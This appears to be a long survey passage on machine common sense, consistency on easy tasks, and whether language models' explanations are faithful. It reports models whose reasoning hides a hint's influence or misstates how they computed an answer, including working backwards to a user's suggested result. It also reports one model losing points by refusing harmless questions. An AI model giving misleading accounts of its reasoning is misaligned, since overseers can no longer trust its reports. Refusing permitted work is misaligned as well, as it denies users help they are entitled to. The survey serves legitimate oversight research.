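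Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, conclude that solving it does not demonstrate common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to do the same task. They cite Yanai Elazar and others, who attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, remaining clues in the sentences and leaks from training data. Scoring sentences individually can overstate a system's ability. A model that gets 10% of the sentences wrong could fail on as many as 20% of the pairs, if each mistake is in a different pair.

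Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in a 2011 email to one of the designers. He expected engineers to find clever ways to solve this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. For example, a fine-tuned model might use the fact that large things don't fit into small containers to interpret a pronoun, but not to plan how to pack a suitcase.

This criticism is strongest for systems trained on thousands of similar problems. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 88% without such training, though OpenAI found many of the test sentences in its training text. The designers' argument shows only that this test could not establish that language models have common sense, not that they lack it.

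### Later tests with written questions

Researchers wrote many more tests of common sense in the following years. HellaSwag describes the beginning of an everyday scene and offers four continuations. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and PIQA covers practical matters such as the uses of household objects.

The best models are now close to people on several of these tests. People get more than 95% on HellaSwag, according to *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026), and OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Jev, a model that chooses among the options it receives without writing out any reasoning. Jev scored 93.5% on HellaSwag and 89% on CommonsenseQA, where people had scored about 89% in 2019. Each of Jev's scores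 comes from 200 questions, so the margin of error is three or four points.

A high score on these tests does not guarantee common sense on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ranked 23 open-weight models on four of the tests, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, and compared the results with rankings on eight other tasks that require everyday knowledge. The test rankings were useful for predicting which models could follow a character's false belief or notice that a story was physically impossible, but poor for predicting which could recognise sarcasm or a speaker's emotions. The top three models on a test and the top three on a task typically had only about one model in common.

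Repairing the tests did not make them more predictive. WinoWhat paraphrases the sentences in WinoGrande, but its rankings matched those for false beliefs much less closely (a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande). Much of the predictive power may also come from general ability. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant, although 23 models are too few to rule out a real link. They tested no frontier models, which score so near the maximum on the older tests that those tests would hardly separate them.

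### How a language model acquires common sense

A language model learns to predict text, and everyday facts make text easier to predict, so it can learn them without anyone entering them as rules. After "The glass slid off the table and", the word "smashed" is more likely than "melted". A change to the weights that captures what happens to falling glass will reduce the model's prediction error on many different stories, even if none of them states that glass is fragile. A model can therefore learn facts that Lenat thought nobody would write down.

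However, text gives a distorted picture of the world. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found that texts mention murder several times as often as blinking, because writers leave out what is too ordinary to report. Images and video supply some of the missing information, such as the usual size of things and how they move. Feedback from people or a program during reinforcement learning helps too, but it corrects only the kinds of mistakes that come up in training.

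A model trained this way has no list of facts to update when the robot moves the cup. Writers normally mention what changes and let readers assume the rest, so a model that continues stories well will usually keep the cup white. An explicit model of the scene would instead store the cup and the spoon as separate objects, record that the spoon is inside the cup, and apply a rule that contents move with their container.

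That rule covers both a spoon in a cup and a hamster in a top hat, even if nobody has ever written about the hamster. This reliability in new cases is one attraction of the causal models that Lake and colleagues called for. But such models need a source of objects and rules, and the Cyc project showed how hard it is to supply them by hand.

Learning to predict can also lead a network to build something like an explicit model on its own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match.

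Such a model may still be wrong in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes in New York. One gave valid directions almost every time but had not learned the city's layout. The street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, its accuracy fell to 67%.

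### Possible and impossible events

Tests of physical common sense often use no language. Psychologists show infants two events, one of them impossible, and measure how long they look at each. Infants tend to look longer at an event that violates their expectations. IntPhys, a benchmark from 2018, applies the same idea to machines. For example, if a screen rises in front of a ball or an empty spot, then drops again, and nothing enters or leaves in the meantime, a ball should not have appeared or disappeared.

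| | Ball there at the end | No ball at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ball there at the start | Possible | Impossible |
| No ball at the start | Impossible | Possible |

Each beginning and each ending occurs once in a possible clip and once in an impossible one. A system cannot tell from any single frame whether a clip is possible, so it has to connect what came before the screen with what came after. The design resembles a Winograd pair, in which a crude rule is right only half the time. According to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020), systems train only on possible clips, which prevents them from learning what the impossible ones look like.

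A video model can take the test without answering a question. It predicts each part of the clip, and researchers measure how far the prediction is from what happens:

surprise = average distance between prediction and outcome

A model gets a pair of clips right when its surprise is lower for the possible clip than for the matching impossible one, for example 0.12 against 0.31. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) notes that this measure assumes a model that captures real physics should assign lower surprise to possible events.

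Machines have largely caught up with people on the original IntPhys benchmark. In 2025 researchers at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, was right 98% of the time. *IntPhys* (2018) tested 540 people and found that they also made mistakes, more often when the impossible event happened out of sight.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) uses more complex scenes to test four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their shape and other properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. People were almost always right, whereas most of the models scored around 50%, about what guessing would achieve. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that training V-JEPA on recordings from young children's head-mounted cameras did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2. The recordings were a tiny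 fraction of the video that leading models use, so the experiment does not show whether a large amount of such footage would help.

The gap between 98% and 50% suggests that V-JEPA succeeded partly because the scenes were simple. It does not show whether the models that fail lack the physical principles or only lose track of the objects. For example, a system that mistakes a shadow for a ball will get the physics wrong even if it expects balls to be solid. These scores also predate the frontier models that could control a simulated humanoid in late 2026, so they may understate what current models can do.

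### Everyday trick questions

Language models can also fail to apply physical facts that they have clearly learned. One question that spread online in February 2026 was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The company Opper put the question to 53 models, and only 11 correctly recommended driving. Most of the others recommended walking because the distance was short.

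Any of these models could probably have said that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean. They failed to use the fact, perhaps because advice about short distances nearly always favours walking and people rarely need to say that the car must come along. Bar-Hillel raised this problem of relevance with a similar example, also about whether to walk to a car. People found the question harder than one might expect, and only 71.5% of the 10,000 surveyed for the same test chose driving. Many of the 53 models were small or already old, so the count is weak evidence about the best models of that month.

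SimpleBench contains around 200 questions of this type. One asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan after somebody drops them in over several minutes. The answer is none, because the ice has melted, but the question includes numbers that can prompt an unnecessary calculation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025, compared with 83.7% for a small group of people. Models have improved since then. On *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the easy questions correctly on a single try.

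### Driverless cars in unusual situations

Driving tests common sense outside the laboratory. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways starting November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

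The department also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break on Highway 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. A driver who had never seen one would probably work out that the officer wanted everyone to stay back. Waymo's software has a kind of explicit model, since it tracks nearby vehicles as separate objects, but a patrol car's location does not explain why it is weaving.

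Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), by contrast, reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is good evidence about ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all of the miles, but it reveals little about rare situations. Suppose, for example, that one in every 1,000 miles involves a construction closure, and that the cars are five times as dangerous as human drivers there.

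| | Miles | Injury crashes, people | Injury crashes, driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.9 million | 99.9 | 17.0 |
| Construction closures | 0.1 million | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **100 million** | **100.1** | **18.0** |

The driverless cars would still have 82% fewer injury crashes in total.

Three cars from one fleet made the same mistake at the same closure. Cars that run the same software can all misread a situation in the same way, so an error that would be one person's lapse can recur whenever the situation arises. The incidents do not show that the cars are worse than people in closures, because human drivers enter them too and a fair comparison would require knowing how often.

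## Reliability on tasks that people find easy

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, favouring the most probable ones, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. An ordinary score of 90% doesn't show whether the model always fails the same tenth of the questions or fails each question one time in ten.

### Right once or right every time

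Two measures of repeated tries do tell them apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the probability that all k are right. If every try independently has the same probability p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table applies both measures to the two invented models.

| | One try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of the questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |
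| Slips on any question one time in ten | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

The measure that matters depends on whether anyone can check the answers. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can discard failed proofs, so one success is enough. A company that sends a model's replies straight to customers needs every reply to be right.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain only successes:

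pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. In an example from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a model gets three of five tries right. Five tries make ten groups of three, and only one group contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 10%. Pass@3 is 100%, because every group contains at least one success.

On professional tasks, the share a model gets right at least once can be much higher than the share it gets right every time. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on a set of auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single tries. It got 87% of the tasks right at least once, but only 44% all eight times. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost the same on a single try, at 29% and 28%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash got 18% of the tasks right every time, while Kimi K3 got almost none. An auditor could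 hand over the tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash always gets right, but would have to check everything from Kimi K3. For coding agents, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 (at least one success in three tries) and pass^3 (success on all three).

If Opus 5.5's errors had been independent, it would have got only 0.69⁸, or about 5%, of the tasks right all eight times. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general reason the true figure is higher. Some tasks are easier than others, so p, the chance of getting a task right on one attempt, varies between tasks. Pass^k, the chance of getting a task right on all k attempts, is the average of p^k over the tasks, which is never lower than the kth power of the average p.

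### Humanity's First Exam

Auditing and programming are difficult for people too, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on tasks that most people can do in about a minute. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four close variants. One family uses pictures of coloured lettering, and the task is to give the colour of the second letter of every word, the third letter of every word, every vowel, or the second consonant of every word.

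The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable system. They then wrote variants that changed details such as names, word order or layout, and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. This produced 315 prompt families. They dropped 64 because fewer than three out of four people had solved the original prompt, and another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording or incorrect reference answers.

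Eighteen models answered each prompt six times, without search, code or other tools. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total.

| Model | One try | All four tries at a prompt | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
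| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Small differences between models also grow on families, where Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points, compared with 6.6 points on one try. Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points by refusing harmless questions, which accounts for part of its shortfall.

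Newer models are much more consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026 and was not used to select prompts, scored 54.2% on families, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Steady failures and chance slips

GPT-6.2 Astra's family score is higher than its accuracy on one try would suggest. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families:

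0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

It scored 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few prompts. Its score for four tries at the same prompt is 97.5%, almost as high as for one try. If the four prompts in a family then failed independently of one another, the family score would be

0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90

Most of the difference between 70% and 92.4% therefore comes from repeated errors on the same prompt, and only about two points come from errors clustering in the same family.

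GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the prompts in at least one of four tries. It failed all four tries on the other 2.1%, or about 11 prompts. If those prompts belong to ten families, the model would get 126 of the 136 families right, or 92.6%, which is close to its actual score.

Weaker models vary more from one try to the next. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 83.6% of the prompts right at least once in four tries, but only 52.6% all four times. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. Taking the most common answer from several tries can correct occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help with prompts that the model always gets wrong.

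Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the top models get at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. This is a very lenient test, since a model that never solves one of a family's four prompts can still pass by solving any of the other three. More tries at the same prompt would have barely improved GPT-6.2 Astra's results.

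The better evidence for their conclusion is that models can usually solve the neighbouring prompts. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed only one prompt and got the other three right on all six tries. Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three prompts produced 11 wrong answers combined.

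A small change to a question may have stopped the models from using a skill they have, or the changed question may be harder than it looks. The researchers checked that the variants kept the same logic, but they tested people only on the original prompts, so the second explanation remains possible.

### Changed numbers and altered riddles

An earlier study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), tested small changes to school mathematics problems. The researchers turned 100 word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 percentage points between sets of problems that needed the same steps. Scores fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that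 seemed relevant but wasn't. They suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

Later work weakened this conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which could explain the result for four of those eight. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest with newer models, found that the extra clauses did far less harm once the test excluded clauses that might affect the answer. A model that takes such a clause into account may be making a reasonable guess about what the question means.

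Altered riddles still cause some errors. In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Suppose a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and the boat has room for all of them. One crossing is enough, but a model might give the usual seven-crossing solution, because in almost every version of the riddle in its training text, the boat has room for only one item. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ciphers that hid unlikely messages, giving more familiar answers instead.

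People also make this kind of mistake. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried the question named a real treaty.

### Counting and seeing

Misread images account for about 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. The most common problems are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause and people only spot-checked its labels. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

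More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. The table gives the share of families in which all 16 answers were right.

| Model | Mathematics and symbols, low effort | Mathematics and symbols, highest effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |

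Across all 18 models, greater effort raised the score for following strict instructions by an average of 28.5 points, but the score for counting objects by only 1.9. This is probably because a model can go through a sentence letter by letter in its chain of thought, but writing more about a picture does not recover a detail it missed when it first processed the image. A tool for cropping and enlarging the picture might help, but this test allowed no tools.

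A second test from November 2026 found much lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese company ByteDance, put 2,876 questions about images to eight models. A question normally qualified only if three people independently answered it correctly within 60 seconds. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% of the questions right at least once in three tries (pass@3). On the 131 counting questions, its pass@3 score was 27.5%, and no other model did better. The share of questions that a model gets right on every try can only be the same or lower.

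One question asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, but GPT-6 Astra gave a different wrong answer on each of its three tries (56, 78 and 121). Another question asks for the text in a speech bubble shaped like an explosion. The text is "cirto", but four models answered "grito", the Spanish word for "shout", on every try. This error resembles the answers to altered riddles, because the models gave the word one would expect there instead of the one shown.

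The ring question also casts some doubt on how easy the test is for people. Counting 106 rings in 60 seconds means counting almost two a second without a mistake, unless the layout allows a shortcut. Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models, but they don't say which models, and they publish no overall human score. They also resized the images for some models, while people could zoom in on the originals.

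GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on one try at *Humanity's First Exam*, so its apparent skill at "easy" tasks depends heavily on who chose them. Both groups of researchers looked for questions that models get wrong, so neither score is an estimate of how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use.

### How people compare

Individual people did worse than the best models on *Humanity's First Exam*. Four people attempted each original prompt, using pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. They got 90.8% of their answers right on the 136 original prompts in the final test. The top five models got 96% to 98% on one try at all the test's prompts. The 90.8% figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had removed the prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved. On all 315 candidate prompts, people got 80.3%.

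The selection also put the models at a disadvantage, because at least one model had failed each prompt. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the prompts, but new models probably share some of their predecessors' weaknesses. Both people and models would have scored higher on a random sample of everyday questions, and nobody knows whose scores would have risen more.

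There is no human figure to set beside GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, because nobody asked people the same question several times or gave them the variants. If a person's slips were independent, the chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right would be

0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21

The true figure is probably higher, because people's errors are likely to cluster too. But people are not perfectly consistent on tasks they find easy, particularly tedious ones. When listing the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people missed a letter or added one.

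The tasks that are hard for people clearly differ from those that are hard for models. On mathematics and symbols, people answered 76% of the candidate prompts correctly, while models averaged 98% on the original prompts that remained in the test. On vision, the corresponding figures were 84% for people and 83% for models. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite orders and 0 means no relationship. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

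Some of this reversal may come from how the researchers chose the prompts. A frontier model would get a simple sum right, so a mathematics prompt had to be fiddly enough to cause an error, and people make mistakes on fiddly prompts too. With pictures, a simple question was often enough. Even so, people who supervise a model should be wary of relying on their own sense of difficulty. Someone checking a delivery might go over the model's arithmetic but trust its count of the boxes in a photograph, when the count is more likely to be wrong.

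## Explaining conclusions

People who have to check a model's answers often ask how it reached them. They want the explanation to give good reasons to believe the answer, to be faithful (to report what actually produced the answer), and to be understandable. An explanation can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

Suppose a teacher asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, and a pupil copies "30 cm" from a neighbour. When the teacher asks for an explanation, the pupil writes

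√(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13

5 + 12 + 13 = 30

This explanation justifies the answer and is easy to follow, but it isn't faithful, because the answer came from the neighbour. "I copied it" would be faithful, but it would justify the answer only if the neighbour is good at geometry.

A faithful explanation can leave out details, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires it to identify the important causes of the answer and how they relate. One of the paper's checks is to replace a reasoning step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, that step did not matter.

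### How a model writes its reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the context for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. For example, a model that has written "13" for the third side of a triangle can use that number when it adds up the perimeter. But the network runs through all its layers to choose each token, and the text does not show that computation.

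Training does little to make a model's explanation match the computation that produced its answer, because neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning normally compares the two. Pretraining teaches a model to write the kinds of explanation that people write. Reinforcement learning then usually rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it.

Mistakes sometimes show that a model's written reasoning differs from how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 16 cm for the third side of a triangle, then adds 13 cm and gets the right perimeter. Had it followed its own text, it would have answered 33 cm. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for another sign, contradictory answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes to the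 reverse, with a plausible argument each time.

The text is probably more informative when a task is too long for the network to do without writing anything down. For example, a model that multiplies two ten-digit numbers step by step in text has to write the intermediate results to use them.

### Testing explanations with hints

Researchers cannot simply compare a chain of thought with the true causes of an answer, because they usually don't know the causes. The standard test gets around this by adding one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the steps. The researcher first asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The second time, the question comes with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it, and checks whether the chain of thought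 acknowledges this. Then

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also found that when reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

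Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, using 498 questions. All the hints pointed to a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 answers it influenced, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint.

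| What the hint claims | Influenced answers | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

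(The sixth kind of hint moved the target answer to first place in the list. It rarely changed an answer, so Young left it out of this comparison.)

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the Anthropic study. The higher score does not show that the model had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a looser standard for acknowledgements, and the model may have changed.

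The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. Young's main judge was a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to language models. For the hint about an expert, the main judge gave a rate of 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. A model can write "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argue for C as if it had found the answer independently. The keyword method would count this as faithful, although the text hides the professor's influence.

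Young also searched the reasoning and the final replies separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its replies. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the models were instructed to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the reply would not learn about the hint.

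The test can also underestimate faithfulness. An answer may change for some other reason and happen to match the hint, in which case the model has no influence to report. If 100 answers changed to match the hint, 10 of them by coincidence, and the model acknowledged the hint in 63, the measured rate would be 63%, but the true rate would be 63/90, or 70%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

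A high score would not prove that the rest of an explanation is faithful, since the test covers only the one cause the researchers added. Reading a model's internal activity can reveal more. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small programs trained to detect patterns in that activity. Before the model being studied had written any reasoning, the probes were as accurate at predicting whether it would use a hint as a separate language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than the separate language model. The internal activity therefore contained information about the hint that the separate model could not get from the text.

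### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced some of the computation behind answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 9. They then traced which parts activated which others and tested the result by suppressing the corresponding activity in the original model.

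The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimated the sum at about 92 from "something near 36" and "something near 60". The other found the exact last digit, using a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it justifies the answer in a way anyone can follow, but the researchers found no sign in the trace that the model had used it. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on sums adjusted its weights until it could add, while training on people's explanations taught it to describe the school method.

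In another example, the model had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it could not do directly. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The trace showed that it had worked backwards:

4 / 5 = 0.8

When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new answer. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model actually did the calculation and got the right result whatever the user suggested.

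The tracing worked for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and they chose these examples from that quarter. The examples show that a model can give a false account of its own computation, but not how often this happens. Stated reasons can also be fairly reliable. On the grid puzzles, models' answers usually matched the rules they gave.

### Can a model report its internal state?

A model that could observe its own computation might give better explanations. Asking a model what it is thinking does not show whether it has this ability, because it can imitate the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore inserted a known concept into the network and asked the model to report it.

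To find the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the network's activity after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity after the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". He then added the difference to the network's activity in a new conversation, where the prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. To succeed, the model had to report that it did before naming the concept, because it could otherwise have noticed the concept by reading its own text.

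Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best, so the rate at other settings would be lower. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its false alarm rate is probably below 3%. Lindsey also tested whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found that they did not on unrelated questions where the correct answer was no. Random patterns had less effect, and even at a much greater strength the model noticed only 9 out of 100.

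Opus 4.1 often added details that the experiment could not confirm, such as how intense the thought felt. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented these details.

In a second experiment, Lindsey came closer to asking the model for an explanation. He inserted the word "bread" into its reply, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in the network's activity before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So its account of its own intentions depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text.

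Later tests on other models suggest that noticing a change is much easier than identifying it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that take in images and text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of injected concepts, compared with 9% of random patterns, and had no false alarms. Yet it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. It did so more often (8.7%) when the researchers injected the concept without asking about the model's thoughts, so even its few correct answers may not have come from introspection. Injecting a concept can make a model more likely to write that word.

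*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input. They may only be detecting that something is unusual, without identifying what changed. The paper also cites a study in which injections did make models more likely to say yes, so Lindsey's control result may not hold for every model.

A model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a hidden signal carrying up to 1.66 bits of information about a concept injected into the model, roughly enough to narrow a list of equally likely concepts to a third of its length (2^1.66 ≈ 3.2).

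These experiments test models on a single concept that does not belong in the conversation. Explaining an ordinary answer would be harder, because a model would have to work out which of many normal processes produced it. A 20% success rate on the easier task gives little reason for optimism. The results for Claude come from models released in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### People's reasons for their own choices

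People are often wrong about the causes of their behaviour too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

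Early language models behaved much like these shoppers. In a 2023 study cited by Barez and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position on a new question, but never mentioned the position in their explanations.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring to mind Tide, a popular brand. Eight such cues raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20% on average. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs as a reason, though nearly everyone could remember them. Students said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

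Some of these students may have been right. If 10% would have given the expected word without the cues, the cues explain only about half of the 20% who gave it, and "my mother uses Tide" may be the true reason for the rest. The hint tests have the same difficulty, because an answer can match the hint by coincidence. When asked directly, about a third of the students said the cues had probably had an effect. But for some words, far more students reported an influence than the cues could have affected, so these reports may also have been guesses.

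Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories about what causes what. Someone who believes that shoppers judge stockings by quality will cite quality. They found that people who only read a description of an experiment made predictions very similar to the participants' explanations. On this account, people are right when the real cause is obvious. Lindsey and colleagues explain the addition example similarly, since the model described the usual method of adding instead of the one it used.

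The 1977 studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They were also questioned after they chose, and people might do better if they paid attention to their thinking as it happened. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study does not test introspection, because introspection gives people access to the process of deciding rather than the causes that influenced it. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the stockings without knowing that position affected the comparison. Even if this objection is right, the shopper's explanation would still omit an important cause.

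### Does general intelligence require faithful explanations?

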